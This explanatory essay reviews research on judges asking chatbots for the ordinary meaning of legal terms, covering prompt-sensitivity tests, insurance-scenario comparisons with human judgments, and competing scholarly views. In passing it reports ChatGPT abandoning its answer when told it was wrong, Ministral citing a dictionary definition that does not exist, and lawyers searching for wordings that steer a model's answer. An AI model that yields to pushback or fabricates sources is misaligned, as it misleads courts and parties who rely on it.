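The last assumption is that chatbots are less open to bias than dictionaries or the courts' traditional rules of interpretation. Newsom thought full disclosure would limit manipulation, and he published his questions and the names of the models. Even so, nobody can repeat his experiment exactly, because companies change their models and hidden instructions, and ordinary chat windows don't let users control the random seed.

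Thomas Lee, a former justice of the Utah Supreme Court, and the linguist Jesse Egbert tested how stable ChatGPT's answers were by asking it Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered "yes" 68 times. It answered 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and 14 times that it could be landscaping if certain conditions held. In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, they argue that answers that change when the same question is repeated must be subjective opinion, not empirical fact.

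That conclusion is too strong. Repeated surveys of people also vary, and none of Lee and Egbert's three groups was a plain "no". The better objection is that 100 answers from ChatGPT are not the views of 100 speakers. Lowering the model's temperature setting would make the answers more alike without changing how anyone uses "landscaping". This also undermines Newsom's argument that variation between answers reflects variation between people.

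In another test, Lee and Egbert told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong. It changed its answer and repeated the new one when they asked the original question again. Waldon and his co-authors reply that no judge would report such an obviously biased exchange, and that judges could address both problems fairly easily. They therefore looked for a harder case, in which a careful judge asks an innocent-looking question and still gets a misleading result.

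### "If not, what would you call it?"

For this test, the team used Ministral-8B, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI. They set the temperature to 0.1, which makes the output fairly predictable, and fixed the seed so that others could reproduce it. Newsom's original questions produced answers much like those he had received. According to the model's output, installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping", but the more precise term was "hardscaping", meaning work with materials such as stone and concrete.

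The researchers then added one sentence to the trampoline question: "If not, what would you call it?" This time the answer was that such work is "not typically considered" landscaping, and the suggested alternatives included "recreational structure installation".

They describe the added sentence as neutral. It leaves both answers open, but it also raises the possibility of a "no" and asks for help only in that case. A person might reasonably take it as a hint of doubt, which is the sort of inference Waldon studies in pragmatics. Even on that reading, the result counts against the direct query, because a judge could add the sentence out of curiosity and not realize that it had changed the answer.

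Their second example is less persuasive. They replaced Newsom's request for "the ordinary meaning" of "physically restrained" with a question about the "kinds of meanings" associated with the phrase. Ministral listed six, including being held back emotionally or psychologically. They say this contradicts the earlier answer, which emphasized physical force. But asking for several meanings tends to produce a longer and looser list, and the new answer still began by describing restraint "by physical means".

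The authors present the exercise as a proof of concept. They note that larger models may be less sensitive to small changes, and that each result was a single answer from a single seed, so it may not be typical even of Ministral. Because they searched for wordings that would change the answer, the test shows that such wordings exist, but not how often a judge would come across one by chance.

The danger is greater when a lawyer deliberately searches for a wording of the question that produces a helpful answer. Judges already worry about "dictionary shopping", in which someone looks through dictionaries for a helpful definition. The number of dictionaries is limited, but a question can be worded in any number of ways, and software can now search for effective wordings automatically. The opposing lawyer might see only a neutral-looking question and a confident answer.

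### The checklist

The authors do not want courts to avoid language models altogether. They offer five recommendations for anyone who uses one in legal interpretation:

1. Use open models and interfaces, so that others can examine and rerun them.
2. Record the model, its version and settings, and the complete exchange.
3. Try several models and several wordings.
4. Check factual claims against independent sources.
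5. Bring in people who know linguistics and AI.

Access matters especially in court because each side needs a chance to challenge the evidence. A company may replace the model behind its chatbot, and an appeals court then couldn't question the version the trial judge used. The authors write that nobody can call such a model "to the stand". Scher (2026) raises a related fairness concern, arguing that a judge's reliance on a language model may be an improper ex parte communication, which is contact about a case without the parties present.

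Waldon and his co-authors want users to report the temperature setting and the maximum length of an answer, since a short limit can favor whichever interpretation takes fewer words to explain. They generally recommend starting from a blank session, because earlier exchanges can influence later ones.

These steps make an answer easier to check but don't ensure that it's correct. For example, a model with a fixed seed can repeat the same mistake every time. Using several models and wordings guards better against a lucky or convenient answer, although models with similar training may share the same errors.

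### Asking for arguments instead of answers

The main alternative Waldon and his coauthors propose is "dialectical" use, in which a judge asks the chatbot for the best arguments on each side of a question and then evaluates them. They compare this to talking through a case with a law clerk, who can point out a missed possibility but whose opinion can't justify the ruling. Because the judge doesn't treat the output as evidence of how people speak, even a closed commercial chatbot can be useful, as long as the judge checks its factual claims.

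They demonstrated the method on the phrase from *Deleon* by asking Ministral for the strongest argument that "physically restrained" requires tangible force. The answer included the sentence "The police physically restrained the protester", which most readers would take to involve physical contact. It also included a definition attributed to Merriam-Webster that the authors could not find there or anywhere else online.

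In a new session, they asked Ministral for the strongest opposing argument. Its examples included a child told to stay in a room as punishment and a person who feels unable to leave a crowded room because of social norms. The authors doubted that most speakers would call either person physically restrained, but comparing the two sets of examples led them to notice an ambiguity.

They explain it with the phrase "verbally restrained". When a news report said that Senator Bernie Sanders had "verbally restrained" a colleague who wanted to fight a witness, "verbally" described the means of restraint. Sanders used words to stop a physical fight. But when a sportswriter called the pitcher Andy Pettitte "verbally restrained", "verbally" described the kind of behavior Pettitte restrained. He was careful about what he said.

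"Restrained" is a verb in the report about Sanders and an adjective in the one about Pettitte. Linguists can test for such an ambiguity by making one use of a word carry both senses. "Pettitte was restrained at a press conference, and the senator was as well" sounds odd if Pettitte was being careful and someone was stopping the senator. "Physically restrained" can likewise mean held back by physical means or moving with restraint.

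The authors argue that the first of these meanings is the right one for the sentencing guidelines. The provision just before "was physically restrained" covers anyone who "was abducted", which is something a robber does to a victim, so the restraint probably is too. The guidelines also define the phrase as "forcible restraint" and give being "tied, bound, or locked up" as examples. The other reading would literally cover anyone who kept still during a robbery, even by choice, if that helped the robber.

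This argument is careful, but it leaves open the possible objection that a gun is itself a physical means of keeping a cashier in place. Rosenbaum answers that objection more directly in her own concurrence, reasoning that a pointed gun doesn't bind or confine the victim's body or apply any force to it.

The chatbot's contribution is also hard to measure. Ministral's answers never stated the distinction between means and behavior. Five specialists in language, computing and law drew it from examples they partly disbelieved. A busy judge might have missed the distinction or relied on the invented dictionary entry. To show that the method helps, researchers would need to compare judges who use it with judges who don't. The case also doesn't show a direct query leading a judge to the wrong result, since Newsom and the authors agree that the phrase requires physical force.

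In February 2025 the authors and Jonathan Wroblewski summarized the article's linguistic analysis in a letter to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines. That April, the Commission proposed limiting the longer sentence to cases in which a robber restricts someone's movement "through physical contact or confinement". The proposal matches their reading, but they don't claim to have caused it. At least five appeals courts already required more than a pointed gun for the longer sentence, and the Commission was responding to disagreement among the courts.

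### What textualists should ask

The last argument concerns textualism as much as chatbots. Newsom described the ideal test of ordinary meaning as a survey asking every living speaker of American English what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. Waldon and his co-authors doubt that even this survey would work, because people can't always explain how they use words, and an answer given in the abstract may not fit a particular law.

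Waldon and his coauthors return to the rule against vehicles in a park. If it bans "cars, trucks, and other vehicles", it arguably covers motorcycles but not roller skates. If the list is "cars, bicycles, skateboards, wheelchairs, and other vehicles", roller skates seem to belong. In Madrid's Retiro Park, which has a large lake, "vehicles" might include canoes. A single definition of "vehicle" can't explain all three readings. They accept that some expressions, such as "thirty-five years", keep much the same meaning across settings, but they think judges should stop assuming that most terms do.

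Waldon and his coauthors also distrust some older tools for this reason. They warn judges against relying on a dictionary to decide which meaning a word has in a statute, though it can show which meanings the word may have. They favor tools that account for the surrounding text, including some of the traditional rules for interpreting lists.

Colorado Lawyer describes a 2026 article in which Newsom and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, distinguish the abstract "ordinary meaning" of words from people's "ordinary understanding" of them in a particular setting. They still think language models may help judges discover that understanding. A judge could give a chatbot the whole clause and its background, which would largely answer the complaint about missing context. But the judge would still need evidence that the model's interpretation matches readers' understanding, and that an equally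 fair wording of the question would not reverse it.

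## Do language models read legal texts as ordinary people do?

Waldon, Abhishek Purushothama, Junghyun Min and Nathan Schneider put the insurance scenarios from Waldon's 2023 study to 15 language models, varied the wording of the questions, and compared the results with people's answers. All 15 models' answers changed with the wording, and none matched people's answers more than moderately. The team presented an early version, *Not ready for the bench*, at a workshop in Suzhou in November 2025. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) published the revised study, *Prompting from the bench*, at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability, in Montreal the following June.

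### Nine ways to ask the same thing

Each of the 138 scenarios describes a policy and a loss. In the basic version, the model is told to consider how ordinary English speakers would understand one named term, such as "internal source", and is then asked whether the insurance covers the policyholder, "yes or no". The other eight versions keep the same policy and facts but put "no" before "yes", offer lettered options in one order or the other, have the model agree or disagree with a statement, or add a negative.

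Fourteen of the models have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Some were only pretrained, while others were also instruction-tuned. The fifteenth was GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained more extensively. The researchers favored lightly trained models because Newsom's case for chatbots rests on the everyday text they learn from in pretraining.

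For each question, the team added up the probability that the model's first word would be "yes", in any capitalization, and did the same for "no". They counted the likelier answer as the model's judgment. They also read all 1,242 answers from one of the largest models, and this method nearly always gave the same result as reading the text.

Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. Coin flips would produce about eight, since nine fair coins all land the same way once in 256 throws on average. The models weren't answering at random, however, because some were strongly biased toward one answer. A model that always answers "yes" gives contradictory judgments when a negative reverses what "yes" means. With the largest Llama model, adding a negative to the "agree" version shifted the share of "covered" judgments by 44 percentage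 points before instruction tuning and 46 after it.

In the basic format, three models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios, and three others did so for at least 127. The authors compare them to stopped clocks.

GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same judgment on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 scenarios, compared with about 25 expected from coin flips. Some of its remaining inconsistencies came from questions that are awkward for anyone, such as whether one disagrees with a negative statement. Without the four most troublesome wordings, GPT-4 gave the same judgment on the other five in 92 scenarios. In the remaining third, its judgment still varied even among these easier wordings.

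But consistent answers do not show that a model judges as people do. The smallest Llama model gave the same answer across those five wordings in 109 scenarios, more than GPT-4 did, and its judgments had almost no relation to people's.

The study also has no comparable figure for people. People in 2023 answered only one version of the coverage question, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers under the other eight. Waldon's work with Degen on answer options suggests that some would have. But however people would behave, a judge who reports a chatbot's answer to one wording needs to know that a fair rewording would not reverse it.

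### The leaking paint

The team compared the models with people by measuring how much of the variation in human answers across scenarios each model's probabilities could account for. This share, called R², runs from 0 to 1. GPT-4's best result was 0.60, with the basic question. The largest instruction-tuned Llama model reached 0.52, and no other model got above 0.27.

With an R² of 0.60, the researchers could use GPT-4 to predict the majority's view correctly in 83% of scenarios. Always guessing "covered" would have been right in 61%. The 83% is probably too high, because the researchers used the human answers to decide how strongly GPT-4 had to lean towards "covered" before they counted it as a prediction of coverage, and a judge with a new case would not have those answers.

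In the example chosen to show a large error, a sculptor named Belinda has home insurance that covers damage from a sudden, unforeseen "flow of water from an internal source". She fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her work in. The tub cracks, and paint seeps through the floor and damages the walls.

Let D be the probability GPT-4 gives to "covered" minus the probability it gives to "not covered". If the model tracked the public perfectly, the share of people who thought the loss was covered would be:

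Human share = 0.5 × D + 0.5

For Belinda's claim, D was 0.85, so the share of people who thought the insurance covered it should have been 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 = 0.925, or 92.5%. The actual share was 17%.

The example is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it appears from the numbers, because the model and the people answered different questions. GPT-4 had to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house plainly is one. People who took the 2023 questionnaire judged whether the policy covered the claim, with no term singled out, so they could take into account that paint isn't water. GPT-4 may have given a reasonable answer to its narrower question, and the same difference in wording could have reduced its agreement with people in other scenarios.

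Across the scenarios as a whole, GPT-4's judgments were far more decisive than the public's. The slope and crossing point that Purushothama and colleagues report imply a best-fit line of about 0.26 × D + 0.565. On that line, when GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", a little over 80% of people agreed on average. When it put all its probability on "not covered", about 30% of people still thought the policy paid. A judge who took GPT-4's near-certainty to mean that nearly everyone agreed would therefore overestimate public agreement, whichever answer the model favored.

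Part of the mismatch is noise in the human data. About 30 people judged each scenario, so where opinion is evenly divided, the measured share will typically be off by about nine percentage points by chance. Even a perfect model would therefore fall short of an R² of 1. The models' scores may also be inflated, because the scenarios and answers have been public since 2023 and may have been in the training data of any model in the study except GPT-2.

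### What the study can say about pretraining

The revised paper's subtitle claims that large-scale pretraining is not sufficient to prepare language models for this work. The experiment supports that claim if "this work" means answering direct queries, but it provides weaker evidence on whether the models have learned how people use words. A model that has only been pretrained is poor at answering questions of any kind, so when it fails a yes-or-no question, it could lack the knowledge, or the question could be a poor way to test for it.

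The results also complicate the warning he and his co-authors gave in their law review article that later training pulls chatbots away from everyday language. Of the six models that the team tested both with and without instruction tuning, four matched people better with it, and the largest Llama model's R² rose from 0.25 to 0.52. Tuning also had erratic effects, and one mid-sized Llama model went from 80 "covered" judgments in the basic format to none. On balance, the study gives more support to the view that later training helps models match people than to the fear that it makes them worse evidence of everyday language.

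Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that their figures may understate what models can do. They tested no "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and didn't ask the models they did test to reason step by step. The scenarios concern only insurance, and nobody has shown that they represent the questions courts face. They nonetheless conclude that the evidence so far "spectacularly fails to meet the burden of proof". That conclusion is fair for the models tested, but it can't settle what a judge should think of a model released since.

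### GPT-5 and after

Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider took up the missing case in a follow-up without Waldon. They adapted the insurance materials, collected new human judgments, and tested GPT-5 with and without its reasoning step, using fewer wordings than the earlier study. With reasoning, GPT-5's answers were relatively steady when the wording changed, but they still didn't correlate well with people's. LegIT, the Georgetown group to which Waldon, Schneider and Tobia belong, lists the paper at CoNLL 2026, a conference on computational language learning, in its publication list, *Academic Research*.

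This is better evidence for Waldon's position than most of the 2026 study, because it separates two complaints that had always come together, instability and disagreement with the public. Better models are becoming more stable, but a model can reason its way to the same answer every time and still disagree with the public, perhaps because most people don't reason carefully about a policy when they read it. That explanation is a guess, and GPT-5 is no longer a current model.

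Other results from 2026 are mixed, and none repeats the insurance test on the newest systems. The study most similar to that test, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), compared 26 language models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, a standard used in much of the law. The models' answers were generally similar to people's. They were measurably higher or lower on 19 questions, but the gap was extreme on only four, meaning that a randomly chosen model answer would fall on the same side of a randomly chosen human answer at least 80% of the time.

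The models' answers also varied less than people's and appeared more favorable to government and corporations. The narrow spread is consistent with GPT-4's answers to the insurance scenarios. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) found something similar outside the law in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*. Reasoning models failed to reproduce the spread of human judgments about how likely a conclusion was when the premise didn't guarantee it. This matters more for a court than in most uses of AI, because a judge often needs to detect disagreement among readers.

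Reasoning doesn't guarantee stable answers in every legal task either. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme asked commercial models with a reasoning step which party should win a case, and the same model could give different answers to the same question. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) reports a test of 19 models, including reasoning models, on constitutional reasoning. Logically irrelevant features swayed the models heavily, and they labeled fewer than 70% of about 196,000 items correctly. Both tasks are harder than deciding what "internal source" conveys, and neither uses lay opinion as the standard. The results are therefore only weak evidence about ordinary meaning, but they are a reason to check each new use separately.

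### The case for the models

Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made the best-known argument for using language models to interpret contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). After a series of case studies, they concluded that the method was "good enough for many cases" in which courts now use more expensive ones. They claimed that models are useful for their price. Someone who can't afford a survey or an expert witness would still have an imperfect reading of the contract without a chatbot.

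In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tested a narrower idea, asking a model what percentage of the public would call a given thing a vehicle rather than what "vehicle" means. They compared its answers with a survey Tobia published in 2020, in which about 2,800 English speakers said whether things such as buses, bicycles and ambulances were vehicles. According to Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), the model's answers correlated significantly with the survey. Engel and McAdams call their claim modest, and it depends on using the right prompting techniques.

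Asking for a percentage at least allows the model's answer to reflect disagreement. But an older OpenAI model did poorly at much the same task in Waldon's 2023 study. The success with "vehicle" is also limited to one word, which legal scholars have discussed since Hart, and one survey, which was already public.

Eric Martínez offers stronger evidence because he used questions of ordinary meaning that American courts had decided. He put them to judges, lawyers, lay people and language models. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those where lay people had a clear majority. In the published version, *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez concludes that leading models' predictions of linguistic consensus "reliably match, though do not exceed" those of judges using dictionaries and the traditional rules of interpretation. This held after he allowed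 for the possibility that a model already had information about the case.

Martínez's 83% matches the figure in Waldon's study partly by coincidence, because Martínez dropped the close questions, while Waldon's team kept them and adjusted the cut-off for GPT-4. Still, in both datasets GPT-4 usually agreed with the public and was wrong too often to ignore.

Critics have focused most on reliability. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi took five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each, and found that language models' answers varied widely across the paraphrases. He had earlier been more optimistic, writing that language models held "considerable promise" for answering legal questions quickly and objectively.

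*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), an article on contracts that defends the use of models, contains a good reply to Choi. Choi measured how far the probabilities spread, but the parties care how often the final verdict changes. A model whose probability of "covered" varies between 70% and 95% is unstable, but it still gives the same answer every time. Some of Choi's machine-written paraphrases also changed the wording substantially, as Purushothama and colleagues point out, so a shift in the answer may sometimes have been correct.

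The reply doesn't apply to the 2026 study, which did count verdicts and kept the question's content fixed. GPT-4's verdict flipped at least once in 133 of the 138 scenarios, though usually under only one or two of the nine wordings.

*Generative Gap Filling* also argues that a model's uncertainty is measurable, so lawyers can choose when to trust it. The measurements would help a great deal if they could be taken at face value, but a probability of "yes" describes how likely the model is to produce that word next. GPT-4's figures would have needed considerable rescaling before a judge could use them to gauge how divided the public was, and somebody would have to collect human answers to work out the scale.

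In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein give a more general account of what is missing. They identify a reliability gap, because models are not always consistent, and an epistemic gap, because a model's statement about ordinary meaning is not necessarily a measurement of it. Better models may close the reliability gap on their own, but closing the epistemic gap requires comparing models' answers with people's on the kind of question the judge is asking.

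### How often may a judge's tool be wrong?

Martínez and Waldon's team therefore disagree largely about what standard the model should meet. Both accept that GPT-4 departed from the lay majority on roughly one in five or six questions. Purushothama and colleagues think this rate defeats the tool's purpose, especially as the model's output doesn't reliably indicate when it is wrong. Martínez compares the model with courts and considers it a useful supplement.

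His comparison is the right place to start, because a judge who doesn't use a chatbot will still use a dictionary, a traditional rule or a personal sense of the language. The 2023 insurance study gave good reason to doubt that personal sense. Waldon's team did not measure how often a judge, or one ordinary reader, would have picked the majority answer in the same scenarios, so it is hard to say that one error in six disqualifies a chatbot.

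Even if models are as accurate as judges, relying on them may carry more risk. Different judges make different mistakes, and an appeals court can correct some of them. If hundreds of judges consult the same model, they may all repeat its mistake, and a lawyer can look for wording that triggers it. If models lean towards corporations, as *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* suggests, their errors in insurance disputes may not fall evenly on insurers and customers, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

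The average also doesn't show where the errors occurred. Waldon's team wrote two-thirds of the insurance scenarios to be clear, although readers didn't always agree. People seldom litigate clear cases, and judges who turn to a chatbot have usually found dictionaries unhelpful. The 78% from decided cases is probably more relevant to them.

Accuracy at picking the majority reading may be the wrong measure. Suppose 55% of readers think an insurance policy covers a loss. A model that answers "covered" matches the majority, but a court might do better to find the clause unclear and interpret it against the insurer. To decide that, a judge needs a good estimate of how much readers agree, and the models have been worse at estimating agreement than at picking the majority reading.

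Scher tested whether GPT-4 Turbo would find the same texts ambiguous as the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit had. The model disagreed with the court in four of eight cases. The sample is small, and judges themselves differ over how much doubt makes a text ambiguous. Still, the test measures judgments about whether a text is ambiguous, and the rules for unclear texts depend on those judgments.

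Pruss and Allen assume for the sake of argument that a language model could reproduce public opinion closely, but they still object to using one to interpret legal rules. They argue that deciding whether a ban on vehicles covers a baby stroller involves a judgment about what the rule ought to do, and that polling the public, or simulating a poll, doesn't give that judgment democratic authority. Because their objection also applies to real surveys, it would count against part of the evidence that Waldon and Tobia put before the Supreme Court in *VanDerStok*.
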